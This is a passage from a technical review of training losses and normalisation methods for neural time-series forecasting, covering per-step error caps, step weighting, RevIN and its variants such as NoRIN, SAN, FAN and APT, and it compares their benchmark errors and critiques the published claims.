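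The choice of cap can greatly affect the error. On Exchange at a horizon of 720, Informer's MSE falls by 1 to 60 percent, depending on the cap, while Reformer's ranges from 2 percent lower to 50 percent higher. Hounie and colleagues describe the 50 percent figure as a reduction, but the raw errors are consistent only with an increase. Choosing the cap on validation data is also unreliable here. For Autoformer, this selected a cap that lowered the test MSE by 18 percent, when another of the six would have lowered it by 49 percent.

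### Caps that fail in training and caps that fail later

Sometimes the network cannot meet the caps even on its training data. Autoformer on Exchange, again with a horizon of 720, exceeded its cap from step 341 onwards, although the multipliers for those steps kept growing. Relaxing the caps helped considerably in this case, but made matters worse for the same backbone and horizon on ETTh1:

| Autoformer, horizon 720 | No caps | Fixed caps | Resilient caps |
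|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange, MSE | 1.852 | 1.526 | 0.995 |
| Exchange, spread | 1.038 | 0.743 | 0.320 |
| ETTh1, MSE | 1.107 | 1.052 | 1.274 |
| ETTh1, spread | 0.557 | 0.278 | 1.208 |

In other cases the network meets every cap in training but exceeds them on test data. Hounie and colleagues show this for Informer on Electricity at a horizon of 720, and attribute it to the usual gap between training and test error. Overfitting alone can cause such a gap, but distribution shift adds to it. The algorithm sets its multipliers from training errors, so it can put the extra weight on the wrong steps if different steps become hard to forecast after training.

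The steps with the largest errors in training often seem to differ from those with the largest errors in testing. For four of the architectures on Electricity, Exchange and Weather, Hounie and colleagues computed the rank correlation between training and test errors across the steps of the horizon. A value of 1 would mean that the same steps are hardest in both periods. The median of the 48 values is about 0.2, and a quarter of them are negative. On Exchange at the longest horizon, the correlation is −0.63 for Informer and −0.69 for the standard Transformer, so the steps with the largest training errors tended to have the smallest test errors. The correlations are weaker with the caps than with ordinary training, which Hounie and colleagues read as a sign that the caps may increase overfitting.

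### Fixed and learned step weights

A simpler alternative is to choose the weights in advance. The Transformer CARD multiplies the absolute error at step i by 1/√i, on the grounds that the distant future is more variable. With H = 96, the first step has almost ten times the weight of the last, and the first quarter of the horizon has 46 percent of the total weight. *xPatch* (2024) replaces this curve with a slower decay based on the arctangent. The foundation model *Kairos* (2025) uses weights proportional to ln H − ln i, which are almost zero at the last step.

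*vLinear* (2026) gives a proof that the 1/√i weights are optimal if the series is a random walk and the errors follow a Laplace distribution. In a random walk, the variance i steps ahead is i times the one-step variance, so the typical error grows with √i. However, the proof treats the errors at different steps as independent, while in a random walk each error includes all the earlier ones. The random-walk assumption also fits exchange rates much better than traffic, where the same hour tomorrow may be easier to predict than this evening.

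These schemes favour steps that are easy to predict, which is the opposite of what caps do. Giving noisy steps less weight makes sense if the aim is the best estimate from noisy data, because their targets carry less information. Caps make sense if a large error at a particular step is harmful in itself. Hounie and colleagues argue that fixed weights cannot guarantee any particular error curve, because the errors also depend on the model and the data.

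Training a model over several forecast steps can trade accuracy at near steps for accuracy at distant ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared a traditional model with one trained for accuracy and stability over several steps. For the median series, the multi-step model was about 3.9 percent less accurate one step ahead, but more accurate overall from the third step onwards.

*Quadratic Direct Forecast for Training Multi-Step Time-Series Forecast Models* (2025) introduces QDF, a method that learns the weights instead. QDF splits the training data, updates the forecaster on one part and then adjusts the weights to reduce the forecaster's loss on another. The weights form a matrix, which can also account for correlations between errors at different steps. With TQNet, a recent Transformer, learning only a separate weight for each step lowered the average MSE on Electricity from 0.175 to 0.166.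 The gains were smaller on ETTh1 (0.449 to 0.443), Weather (0.246 to 0.244) and ETTm1 (0.376 to 0.375). Learning the correlations as well lowered the MSE on ETTh1 to 0.431. Because QDF adjusts its weights using data that the forecaster has not just trained on, it addresses the gap between training and test error more directly than caps do, but it does not limit the error at any step. Wang and colleagues note that the nested training requires more computation.

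Large errors at distant steps may also be a poor guide to where more training would help. *Large Distant Gradients Need Not Be Reliable* (2026) studied models that feed each prediction back in as input. At 45 of 64 forecast steps, following the training gradient from that step alone would, in the median case, raise the loss on held-out data. Networks that output the whole horizon at once may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to add weight to a step just because its error is large.

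### Why caps do not protect against anomalies

Loss shaping controls where in the horizon the errors fall. Hounie and colleagues did not test it on injected anomalies, and there is little reason to expect it to help. Because training windows overlap, scattered faults raise the training loss by about the same amount at every step. Gaussian anomalies with a standard deviation of 2 in 10 percent of targets add 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 to the expected squared error at each step. The three losses in the first example become 0.6, 0.7 and 1.1, all above the cap of 0.5. The multipliers then grow at every step, adding weight to false and correct targets alike.

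Methods that discount rare large errors treat each error individually, regardless of its forecast step. MAE limits the influence of each error, and *Deep Imbalanced Time-Series Forecasting via Local Discrepancy Density* (2023) gives large errors less weight if they are improbable. Hounie and colleagues acknowledge that their method can do the opposite, giving up average accuracy to reduce large errors at particular steps. The user may want this if a real but rare evening peak causes those errors, but if a faulty meter causes them, the network trains harder on false values.

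The risk is greater when the limits apply to individual samples. *Feasible Learning* (Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues, 2025) limits the loss on every training sample, with a multiplier for each. A sample with a false target would then gain weight for as long as its loss stayed above the limit. The relaxed version of the method, which loosens the limits as little as possible, would reduce the pressure to fit false targets but would not identify them.

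A forecaster can keep its error within the cap at every step and still get the shape of the series wrong, because each cap applies to a single step. *The Procrustean Bed of Time Series* (2025) therefore classes loss shaping with methods that only partly make up for the failure of MSE and MAE to account for dependence between values at different steps.

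## Normalising each window and restoring its scale

The methods described so far change how much each error counts in training, but they do little when a series later shifts to a level absent from the training data. The usual remedy is to normalise each look-back window using its own mean and standard deviation, then reverse this on the forecast. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022) introduced this method as RevIN in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift*. Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2024) write in *How Much Can Time-related Features Enhance Time Series Forecasting?* that almost all models of recent years use it.

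### How RevIN works

For a window x with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the program takes five steps:

1. It subtracts μ from every value and divides by σ.
2. It multiplies the result by a learned number α and adds a learned number β.
3. It passes these values to the backbone f, which outputs a forecast.
4. It subtracts β from the forecast and divides by α.
5. It multiplies by σ and adds μ.

In one line:

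ŷ = σ · [f(α(x − μ)/σ + β) − β]/α + μ

The official code, *RevIN* (2022), computes μ and σ separately for each series in each window. The learned parameters α and β are the same for every window. A small constant added to the variance prevents division by zero.

Suppose a building's load cycled through 90, 100, 110 and 100 kilowatts during training, and demand has since risen by half.

| | Inputs | Mean | Standard deviation | Scaled by training statistics | Scaled by the window's own |
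|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In training | 90, 100, 110, 100 | 100 | 7.1 | −1.4, 0, 1.4, 0 | −1.4, 0, 1.4, 0 |
| After the rise | 135, 150, 165, 150 | 150 | 10.6 | 4.9, 7.1, 9.2, 7.1 | −1.4, 0, 1.4, 0 |

Normalising with the training statistics now puts every input far outside the range the network was trained on. Normalising with the window's own statistics instead gives the network the same four numbers as before, so it outputs −1.41 for the next step, as it did in training. Step 5 converts this to 150 − 1.41 × 10.6 = 135 kilowatts, which is correct.

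### What the rescaling imposes on a forecaster

Write F for the whole pipeline, from raw window to final forecast. Apart from the effect of the small constant, RevIN guarantees that

F(kx + c) = k · F(x) + c for any c and any positive k.

If every input rises by 50, the forecast rises by 50, and if every input doubles, so does the forecast. The method builds in this rule, so the network does not have to learn it from data and cannot learn exceptions to it.

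In *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, Toner and Darlow (2024) show that with a linear backbone with weights A and bias b, the forecast becomes μ + A(x − μ) + σb. They prove that this is an ordinary linear model with two restrictions: the weights for each forecast step sum to 1, and the bias grows in proportion to σ. Adding α and β does not enlarge the set of forecasts the model can produce.

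Weights that sum to 1 suit an exchange rate, which has no fixed level to return to, better than a series that always returns to the same average. Suppose each value's deviation from the average is 0.9 times the previous deviation plus noise. Many steps ahead, the best forecast is the long-run average, which an ordinary linear model can store in its bias. A model with RevIN has to estimate that average from the window instead. Even with the best possible weights, this raises the MSE at distant steps by about 17 percent with a 96-value window and 45 percent with a 24-value window.

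### Which parts of RevIN matter

Berthelier and colleagues trained PatchTST with and without the parts of RevIN on Electricity, Traffic, a set of solar power records, and synthetic sine waves with trends. They tested it on later dates and on users (clients or sensors) that were not in the training data. Most results are averages over five random seeds, but those for the longer Traffic settings use only one. Global scaling uses one mean and one standard deviation for all users together. The table gives test MSE.

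| Data | Inputs, outputs | No scaling | Global scaling | RevIN | RevIN, loss in normalised space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 168, 24 | 61.16 | 23.55 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Electricity | 504, 504 | 60.82 | 23.04 | 1.22 | 0.87 |
| Traffic | 168, 24 | 14.44 | 6.51 | 7.30 | 7.27 |
| Traffic | 504, 504 | 17.87 | 6.99 | 8.28 | 8.25 |
| Solar | 168, 24 | 2.74 | 2.35 | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| Solar | 504, 504 | 2.52 | 3.59 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
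| Synthetic | 100, 20 | 3.3 million | 5,600 | 3.68 | 3.68 |

These scores are not on the standardised scale of the usual benchmarks, so they are comparable only within a dataset.

Removing α and β changes none of the RevIN scores by more than 0.01. Kim and colleagues seem to have intended these parameters to learn a fixed difference between the statistics of the window and those of the horizon. Berthelier and colleagues explain that α and β cannot do this because step 4 exactly reverses step 2, so the backbone still has to produce any such difference itself. Berthelier and colleagues also tried a separate map on the output side, with starting values taken from the average difference in the training data. This lowered the error by 15 percent on the synthetic series, where the difference is constant by design, but failed on real data, where the difference keeps changing.

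Much of the huge gain on Electricity comes from differences between clients rather than change over time. The clients differ enormously in size, so scaling them all by one shared standard deviation makes a small client's daily cycle almost flat. For clients that were in the training data, RevIN cuts the MSE from 20.56 to 8.52, a factor of 2.4 instead of 25. On the usual benchmark, which scales each client separately, Toner and Darlow report an MSE of 0.134 for the linear model DLinear at a horizon of 96, with or without instance normalisation.

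Some of the differences may also come from incomplete training. Berthelier and colleagues repeated the experiment with DLinear, which scored 9.14 on unseen Electricity clients without scaling and 60.96 with global scaling. Global scaling doesn't change which forecasts a linear model can produce or how squared error ranks them, so two fully trained models would have scored the same. All variants used the same small learning rate, which probably suited some scalings better than others.

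### Why global scaling wins on Traffic

RevIN performs worse than global scaling on Traffic in all four settings, and the same holds for DLinear. Berthelier and colleagues suggest that Traffic varies little between periods and between sensors, and that rescaling each window makes the data less alike. They cite the energy distance, which measures how far apart two sets of windows are compared with the distances within each set. The energy distance between the training and test periods rises from 0.32 for the raw data to 0.92 after instance normalisation.

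But the energy distance depends on the units. Global scaling raises the distance between periods on Traffic to 1.39, even though shifting the data and dividing it by a single number cannot make two periods more or less alike. Comparing the two scaled versions is fairer. On Traffic, window scaling gives the smaller distance both between periods (0.92 against 1.39) and between sensors (0.45 against 4.29). On Electricity it gives the larger distance between periods (0.64 against 0.05), yet RevIN forecasts Electricity far better, so the distances don't explain the errors.

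I think a more likely cause is the loss of information about the level, another weakness that Berthelier and colleagues describe and illustrate with a signal that saturates. Suppose a tank fills by 10 units an hour and is full at 100. The window 50, 60, 70, 80 is followed by 90, and the window 70, 80, 90, 100 is followed by 100. The two windows are identical after normalisation, so a forecaster with RevIN must predict the same rise for both. If the two cases are equally common, training with squared error gives forecasts of 85 and 105, each wrong by 5. Road occupancy also has limits, and a sensor's level, which global scaling preserves, may indicate how close the road is to them.

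### Gains by backbone and dataset

*NoRIN* (Zhang and Xiao, 2026) tested RevIN on six backbones with three random seeds each. The table shows the MSE without and with RevIN for four of the backbones at a horizon of 336.

| Backbone | Exchange | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informer | 1.292 → 0.504 | 1.300 → 0.554 | 2.588 → 0.460 | 0.530 → 0.436 |
| iTransformer | 1.575 → 0.402 | 0.640 → 0.514 | 1.307 → 0.447 | 0.432 → 0.387 |
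| PatchTST | 1.200 → 0.370 | 0.476 → 0.457 | 0.528 → 0.429 | 0.375 → 0.370 |
| DLinear | 0.454 → 0.375 | 0.503 → 0.489 | 0.571 → 0.421 | 0.381 → 0.381 |

The gains are largest on Exchange and ETTh2 and for the Transformers. Without RevIN, PatchTST has more than twice the error of DLinear on Exchange, but with RevIN their errors are about the same. So much of the apparent weakness of deep networks on drifting data comes from the scale of their inputs, and a comparison between two backbones is not very informative if only one of them normalises its windows.

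Linear models show the same pattern across datasets. Toner and Darlow fitted them by exact least squares, which rules out differences in training. At a horizon of 720, instance normalisation cut the MSE from 0.900 to 0.380 on ETTh2 and from 1.392 to 0.992 on Exchange. It barely changed the MSE on Traffic, from 0.450 to 0.448, and slightly raised it on Electricity, from 0.197 to 0.203.

Results are least predictable at the longest horizon on Exchange. In Zhang and Xiao's tests, RevIN cut PatchTST's MSE there from 1.766 to 1.147 but raised DLinear's slightly, from 1.142 to 1.164. TimesNet with RevIN averaged 2.27 over three seeds with a standard deviation of 1.93, so at least one run must have had a very large error. A single published score for RevIN on this task is therefore weak evidence of whether it helps.

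### Where to compute the loss

Kim and colleagues compute the training loss after step 5, in the original units. Berthelier and colleagues got better results by computing it before step 5, on a target scaled by the window's μ and σ. On Electricity, this lowers the MSE from 0.93 to 0.59 (last column of their table).

The two losses differ only in how they weight the windows. An error of one unit in normalised space is an error of σ in the original units, so the squared error is σ² times as large. A window with ten times the standard deviation of another therefore has a hundred times its weight when the loss is computed in the original units. Computing the loss in normalised space removes this factor, which helps most when the series differ greatly in size. The improvement on Solar and Traffic is small.

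*A Comparative Study on How Data Normalization Affects Zero-Shot Generalization* (Ahmed, Krompass and colleagues, 2025) found the same for foundation models, which train on series with very different scales. On datasets left out of pretraining, computing the loss on normalised values reduced MASE, the absolute error relative to that of a naive forecast, from 1.62 to 1.03 for the model GTT and from 1.33 to 1.11 for LightGTS.

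When the loss is computed in normalised space, an almost flat window causes problems if the series then becomes active, because dividing the target by a tiny σ produces enormous values. Ahmed and colleagues therefore discard normalised values beyond 10. Berthelier and colleagues removed the most extreme windows, which had long stretches of zeros in place of missing readings.

Ahmed and colleagues also compared ways of scaling the pretraining data. Averaged over four foundation models, the MASE on unseen datasets was 1.02 with RevIN, 1.06 when they standardised each pretraining dataset as a whole, and 9.38 with raw values. The models pretrained on standardised datasets also used the window's mean and standard deviation at test time, because the window is the only data available for scaling an unseen series. The small gap between RevIN and dataset standardisation therefore does not mean that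 window statistics are unnecessary.

### One false value in the window

The mean and standard deviation are sensitive to outliers. If a false reading of 50 replaces one value in a window of 96 values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the mean rises to 50/96 ≈ 0.52. The average squared value becomes (95 + 2,500)/96 ≈ 27.0, so the standard deviation rises to √(27.0 − 0.27) ≈ 5.2. After normalisation, the pattern in the other 95 values has about a fifth of the height it would have without the false reading.

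A natural fix is to use statistics that one outlier barely changes. The median replaces the mean, and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median, replaces the standard deviation. For normally distributed data, 1.4826 times the MAD equals the standard deviation. Zhang and Xiao propose another option, compressing large values with a curve. The table shows what the backbone receives in each case.

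| True or false reading | RevIN | Median and 1.4826 × MAD | Median, MAD and arcsinh curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary high, 1 | 0.09 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| ordinary low, −1 | −0.29 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| false reading, 50 | 9.6 | 50 | 5.0 |

Normalising with the median and MAD preserves the ordinary pattern but passes the false reading on at full size. RevIN flattens the pattern, but it also limits the false reading, because no single value in a window of 96 can exceed √95 ≈ 9.7 after normalisation.

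The effect of the flattening depends on the backbone. In a linear backbone, dividing by σ and later multiplying by σ cancel out, except in the bias term σb, which becomes 5.2 times as large, so the ordinary readings contribute to the forecast exactly as they would have without the fault. A nonlinear network may respond quite differently to a pattern at a fifth of its usual height, and step 5 multiplies any error in its output by 5.2.

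If the loss is computed in normalised space, the larger σ is useful in training because it makes the same error in original units count only about a twenty-seventh as much. Training pairs with a large spike in the input therefore have little influence on the weights.

A meter stuck at one value causes the opposite problem. Step 5 then multiplies the network's output by a standard deviation close to zero, so the forecast stays at the stuck value.

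### Tests of outlier-resistant statistics

Fu and Yang (2025), in *Noise or Signal?*, compared RevIN with a version that uses the median and MAD, which they call R²-IN. The backbone was always DLinear, with 336 inputs. These are some of their test MSEs:

| Data | Horizon | No instance normalisation | RevIN | Median and MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 96 | 13.28 | 104.02 | 12.92 |
| Electricity | 720 | 24.97 | 36.77 | 24.91 |
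| ETTh2 | 96 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.128 |
| ETTh2 | 720 | 0.340 | 0.222 | 0.228 |
| Exchange | 96 | 0.061 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Exchange | 720 | 0.346 | 0.842 | 0.797 |

On Electricity at the shortest horizon, RevIN increases the MSE by 683 percent, while the median version does slightly better than no normalisation. Elsewhere the two versions perform similarly, and on Exchange at 720 steps both have more than twice the error of plain DLinear. Over all tasks, the median version has the best average rank of the five methods compared.

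Fu and Yang attribute the failure on Electricity to extreme outliers that contaminate the mean and standard deviation. There are reasons to doubt this. Toner and Darlow, who saw no failure, report an MSE of 0.134 for the same backbone and horizon. Fu and Yang's MSE is about a hundred times higher even without RevIN. Their MAE in the same experiment is only 0.40, so a few very large errors must account for most of the MSE. This suggests something unusual in how they prepared the data.

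Their measure of outliers is also misleading, as it probably detects flat windows more than outliers. It is the ratio of the standard deviation to the MAD, and it averages about 500 million on Electricity. No meter produces spikes of that relative size. But if more than half of the readings in a window are identical, the MAD is zero, and the ratio becomes enormous even when the other readings are ordinary. The ratio is even higher on Weather, which includes rainfall, a variable that is zero most of the time.

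A variant called R²-IN+ centres on the median but multiplies the forecast by the ordinary standard deviation, outliers included. It scores 12.97 on Electricity at 96 steps, so an inflated standard deviation at the output is not enough to cause the failure. When Fu and Yang repeated part of the comparison on a random subset of the test data, the gap nearly vanished, with an MSE of 56.7 for RevIN and 53.9 for the median version. I take the 683 percent figure as a warning about flat or badly scaled series, not as a measure of how outliers affect RevIN.

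Fu and Yang also built an adaptive method, A-IN, which chooses between the two kinds of statistics for each dataset. It uses RevIN if at least half of the windows have a change point, an abrupt change in the series, in their last quarter, and R²-IN+ otherwise. The reasoning is that a sudden jump may mark the start of a new regime, which RevIN's sensitive statistics will follow.

Electricity had the highest possible change-point score, so A-IN chose RevIN and failed in the same way. A-IN had the worst average rank of all the methods. At 96 steps, its MSE was 127.7 in one run and 195.0 in another, while RevIN's was 104.0. Since A-IN is identical to RevIN on this dataset, these are effectively three runs of one method, and their spread shows how unstable the result is. Reversing the rule gave the best score on the test subset, 47.5, but Fu and Yang tried this on only one dataset and one horizon,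 after they knew which choice had failed.

### Compressing extreme values

Zhang and Xiao's method, NoRIN, replaces the straight-line rescaling with a curve:

z = ε + δ · arcsinh((x − median)/MAD)

The arcsinh function is almost a straight line near zero and grows like a logarithm for large values. The number δ controls how strongly the curve compresses the extremes, and ε corrects for skew. The example in the table above uses δ = 1 and ε = 0. The program applies the inverse curve to the backbone's forecast. RevIN cannot change the shape of a distribution, because subtracting and dividing preserve its skew and the relative size of its extremes.

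When Zhang and Xiao trained δ and ε together with the network, the values drifted within a few epochs to a range where the curve is nearly straight. They therefore chose both values by searching on validation data and kept them fixed during training. NoRIN then had a lower MSE than RevIN in 83 of 90 combinations of backbone, dataset and horizon, by 0.056 on average.

This comparison favours NoRIN in two ways. Only NoRIN had a search of at least 60 trials for each combination, and a quarter of the average gain comes from one case where TimesNet with RevIN was unstable. For iTransformer on ETTm1, RevIN is slightly better at all three horizons. No rival method combines the median and MAD with a linear transformation, so it is also unclear how much of the gain comes from NoRIN's nonlinear one.

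The inverse curve also turns small network errors at the extremes into very large forecast errors. With δ = 1 and ε = 0, outputs of 5.0 and 5.5 correspond to values 74 and 122 MADs above the median. Zhang and Xiao did not add false readings to their data, so their results don't show whether the compression helps against faults.

### When the level changes inside the window

Statistics that resist outliers are slow to follow a real change. Suppose a building's load rises from 100 to 160 kilowatts and stays there, and the last 24 of 96 readings are at the new level. The window's mean is 115 and its median is still close to 100, but future readings will be near 160. The backbone has to predict values about 45 kilowatts above the mean or 60 above the median.

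NLinear, a linear model that subtracts the window's last value instead of its mean, starts from 160 and needs no correction. But if the last reading is faulty, it starts from that false value. Training can partly compensate for either choice. Toner and Darlow show that a linear model can have the same weights whether the mean or the last value is subtracted, and that only the bias differs. On ETTh2 at 720 steps, the MSE was 0.384 with RevIN and 0.406 for NLinear.

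A change that begins after the window ends is harder to handle. RevIN allows the forecast's mean and spread to differ from the window's, since the backbone can output values with a different average. But the backbone must infer the coming change from the normalised shape of the window alone, and windows with the same shape can be followed by different changes. Non-stationary Transformers therefore pass the removed statistics back into the network. Dish-TS and SAN estimate separate statistics for the horizon, and FAN treats the dominant frequencies separately.

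## Plug-in corrections that model how the future will differ

Restoring the look-back window's own mean and spread to every forecast is an overly strong prior, according to *Three-Stage Learning Unlocks Strong Performance in Simple Models* (2026), which experiments with removing only part of these statistics. Most other corrections keep the normalisation and try to supply what it leaves out. Many of them fit one formula:

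ŷ = σ_out · f((x − μ_in)/σ_in) + μ_out

RevIN normalizes the input window with the window's own mean and standard deviation, then uses the same two values to rescale the forecast. The plug-in corrections estimate a separate mean and standard deviation for the forecast, give the backbone extra information, or replace the linear rescaling with a nonlinear one.

### Four earlier methods

Non-stationary Transformers (2022) return the removed statistics to the attention layers, where a Transformer decides how much each time step should draw on the others. A layer makes this decision from the products of two sets of vectors, the queries Q and the keys K. After normalisation, two windows that differ only in level and scale produce the same products. If queries and keys depend linearly on the input, the products for the raw window are σ² times the normalised ones, plus a term that depends on the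 mean and some terms that cancel. The method imitates this with

softmax((τ · QKᵀ + 1Δᵀ)/√d) · V,

where V holds the values to combine and d is the length of the vectors. Two small networks estimate the scale τ and the offsets Δ from the raw window and its statistics. This works only for backbones with attention.

Dish-TS (2023) uses one small network to estimate an input level φ and scale ξ from the window, and another to estimate an output level φ′ and scale ξ′:

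ŷ = ξ′ · f((x − φ)/ξ) + φ′

The second network can place the forecast at any level, including a badly wrong one. Berthelier and colleagues note that training it requires careful regularisation.

SAN (2023) cuts the window and the horizon into slices. It normalises each input slice by its own statistics, predicts the mean and standard deviation of each future slice, and uses those to rescale the forecast:

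ŷⁱ = σ̂ⁱ · f(x̃)ⁱ + μ̂ⁱ for slice i

If daily slices have means of 100, 110, 120 and 130, SAN's statistics predictor can continue with 140, while RevIN restores the overall mean of 115 and leaves the backbone to predict any departure from it. According to *TIFO* (2026), SAN first trains the statistics predictor alone, then freezes it and trains the backbone. Short slices follow a trend more closely but are more sensitive to faults. One false reading of 50 in otherwise standardised data moves the mean of a 24-value slice by 2.1, compared with 0.5 for a 96-value window.

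FAN (2024) removes whole cycles instead of a mean. It applies a Fourier transform to the window, takes out the few frequencies with the largest amplitudes, and gives the remainder to the backbone. A small network g forecasts the removed part:

ŷ = f(x − x_main) + g(x, x_main)

This suits a series whose daily cycle grows or shrinks, which a single mean and standard deviation describe poorly.

### The same corrections on four backbones

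To test its own method, *APT* reran RevIN and three of these corrections under one set-up, with an input length of 336 steps. The backbones include CATS, a Transformer built on cross-attention, and SparseTSF, a very small linear model. The table gives the test MSE without APT for three of the six datasets, averaged over horizons of 96 to 720 steps.

| Test set | Backbone | None | RevIN | Dish-TS | SAN | FAN |
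|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | CATS | 0.168 | 0.165 | 0.173 | 0.175 | 0.167 |
| Electricity | Informer | 0.369 | 0.252 | 0.305 | 0.266 | 0.165 |
| Electricity | iTransformer | 0.169 | 0.164 | 0.166 | 0.159 | 0.172 |
| Electricity | SparseTSF | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.172 | 0.166 |
| ETTh2 | CATS | 0.533 | 0.392 | 0.466 | 0.406 | 0.487 |
| ETTh2 | Informer | 2.883 | 0.658 | 3.261 | 0.939 | 0.624 |
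| ETTh2 | iTransformer | 0.863 | 0.421 | 0.587 | 0.418 | 0.512 |
| ETTh2 | SparseTSF | 0.515 | 0.399 | 0.933 | 0.619 | 0.467 |
| Exchange | CATS | 0.888 | 0.401 | 0.774 | 0.521 | 0.458 |
| Exchange | Informer | 1.640 | 0.587 | 2.105 | 0.410 | 0.591 |
| Exchange | iTransformer | 0.783 | 0.468 | 0.496 | 0.499 | 0.502 |
| Exchange | SparseTSF | 0.352 | 0.478 | 0.531 | 0.350 | 0.443 |

Across the 24 combinations of backbone and dataset, RevIN has the lowest MSE in 10, SAN and FAN in 7 each, and Dish-TS in none. Dish-TS does worse than no normalisation in 10 of the combinations. The ranking depends heavily on the backbone. RevIN is best on all six datasets with CATS but on none with Informer, where FAN is best on five. With iTransformer, SAN is best on four, but only by 1 to 3 percent.

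FAN's success with Informer probably comes more from FAN's own network, which forecasts the main cycles, than from normalisation. On Electricity, all four backbones score between 0.165 and 0.172 with FAN, although Informer is far behind the others without it. SAN is also a substantial model in its own right, with about 422,000 parameters on ETTh1 at a horizon of 720, compared with 445 for SparseTSF and the 14 that RevIN adds.

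### NoRIN: a curve instead of a straight line

NoRIN rescales each window with the curve ε + δ · arcsinh((x − median)/MAD) and inverts it on the backbone's output ẑ:

ŷ = median + MAD · sinh((ẑ − ε)/δ)

Zhang and Xiao regard δ as the strength of the compression, and hold that the curve approaches RevIN's straight line as δ becomes very large. In the general family of curves that NoRIN comes from, this happens only if the divisor inside the arcsinh grows with δ. NoRIN fixes the divisor at the MAD, so a reading 50 MADs above the median ends up 5.2 times as far from the centre as a reading 1 MAD above it, whether δ is 0.8 or 5.

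As the formula stands, δ and ε only stretch and shift values that the curve has already compressed. This is the role of α and β in RevIN, which made almost no difference in the tests by Berthelier and colleagues. In NoRIN, the equivalent numbers matter a great deal. The ablation uses Informer on ETTh1 at a horizon of 96:

| Version | δ | ε | Test MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | – | – | 0.663 |
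| Curve, no tuning | 1 | 0 | 0.490 |
| Curve, δ changed | 4 | 0 | 0.447 |
| Curve, ε changed | 1 | −0.7 | 0.532 |
| Curve, both tuned | 3.96 | −0.64 | 0.430 |

Zhang and Xiao label the untuned curve "RevIN-equivalent", although it compresses extreme values as much as the tuned one. RevIN itself averages 0.494 in this setting in their main experiment. The curve and the outlier-resistant statistics together therefore improve on RevIN by about 1 percent, and tuning δ and ε adds a further 12 percent improvement.

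The tuned values are reproducible, since five independent searches all ended with δ between 3.90 and 3.98 and almost the same test error. A network could in principle learn to undo any stretch and shift, so the benefit probably comes from easier training. A larger δ also makes a given error in the network's output smaller in the original units. Tuning RevIN's α and β with the same search would show how much of the gain depends on the transformation being curved.

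The main experiment also includes SAN and Dish-TS. These are some of the test MSEs at a horizon of 336, averaged over three seeds:

| Backbone | Test set | RevIN | SAN | Dish-TS | NoRIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informer | ETTh1 | 0.554 | 0.553 | 1.438 | 0.481 |
| iTransformer | Exchange | 0.402 | 0.463 | 6.292 | 0.355 |
| PatchTST | ETTm2 | 0.293 | 0.286 | 3.656 | 0.289 |
| DLinear | ETTh2 | 0.421 | 0.421 | 0.546 | 0.419 |
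| TimesNet | ETTm1 | 0.543 | 0.473 | 1.269 | 0.426 |
| FEDformer | ETTh2 | 0.466 | 0.467 | 1.159 | 0.417 |

NoRIN has a lower MSE than SAN in 83 of 90 settings, by 0.043 on average. Most of the seven exceptions are on the two 15-minute datasets, with PatchTST or iTransformer. SAN's average MSE is 0.013 lower than RevIN's, but nearly all of that difference comes from the one setting where TimesNet with RevIN was unstable. Without that setting, the two averages are about equal.

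The Dish-TS scores are hard to interpret. For iTransformer on Exchange, the standard deviation over the three seeds is almost as large as the mean, while *APT* reports an average of 0.496 for the same model and dataset. Much of this difference must come from the implementation or the training settings. Still, *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* also found Dish-TS unstable and left it out of its main comparison for that reason.

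### APT: statistics from the calendar

APT adds information from outside the window, namely the time of day and the day of the week. It can work on top of any normalisation:

1. It takes the timestamps at the start of the look-back window and at the end of the horizon, and looks up a learned vector for each hour and each weekday.
2. It compares the sum of these vectors with a library of prototypes, 30 for hourly data, and replaces it with a weighted average of the three closest. The 168 hours of the week can therefore share what they learn.
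3. Two small networks turn the result into a scale γ and an offset β.
4. The backbone receives γz + β in place of the normalised window z, and the program reverses this on the output before restoring the level.

The transformation has the same form as RevIN's learned α and β, but γ and β now change with the calendar. A nonlinear backbone can respond differently on a Monday morning and a Saturday night. A linear backbone has much less to gain. If its weights for some forecast step sum to s and its bias is b, the forecast in normalised units is

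Σ aₖzₖ + [b + β(s − 1)]/γ.

The weights aₖ on the past values are the same as without APT, so the calendar can only move the forecast up or down.

The networks that produce γ and β are hard to train together with the backbone from the start. APT therefore first trains them for one to five epochs with the backbone frozen, using losses that keep the vectors distinct, spread the use of prototypes evenly and keep γ and β within bounds. These losses depend only on the timestamps and APT's own parameters, so APT can learn how the calendar relates to the data only in the joint training that follows. Even so, skipping the first stage raises the MSE of CATS on Exchange at a horizon of 336 from 0.276 to 0.500.

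Adding APT lowers the MSE in 95 of 120 combinations of backbone, dataset and normalisation, leaves it unchanged in 7 and raises it in 18. Most of the 18 increases are tiny, and 12 are on Traffic and Weather. The largest is for SparseTSF with RevIN on ETTh2, where the MSE rises from 0.399 to 0.470 but the MAE barely changes, so this may be a misprint. The table shows the effect of adding APT to RevIN.

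| Test set | CATS | Informer | iTransformer | SparseTSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.165 → 0.166 | 0.252 → 0.233 | 0.164 → 0.162 | 0.173 → 0.173 |
| ETTh1 | 0.448 → 0.427 | 0.715 → 0.657 | 0.485 → 0.441 | 0.427 → 0.424 |
| Exchange | 0.401 → 0.381 | 0.587 → 0.460 | 0.468 → 0.416 | 0.478 → 0.386 |
| Traffic | 0.421 → 0.416 | 0.874 → 0.753 | 0.412 → 0.415 | 0.445 → 0.445 |

For the three newer backbones, these gains are close to zero on Electricity and Traffic. Both datasets follow the working week, so they should show the largest gains if the calendar were the reason. A 336-hour window already covers two full weeks, which lets a good backbone infer the weekday from the data.

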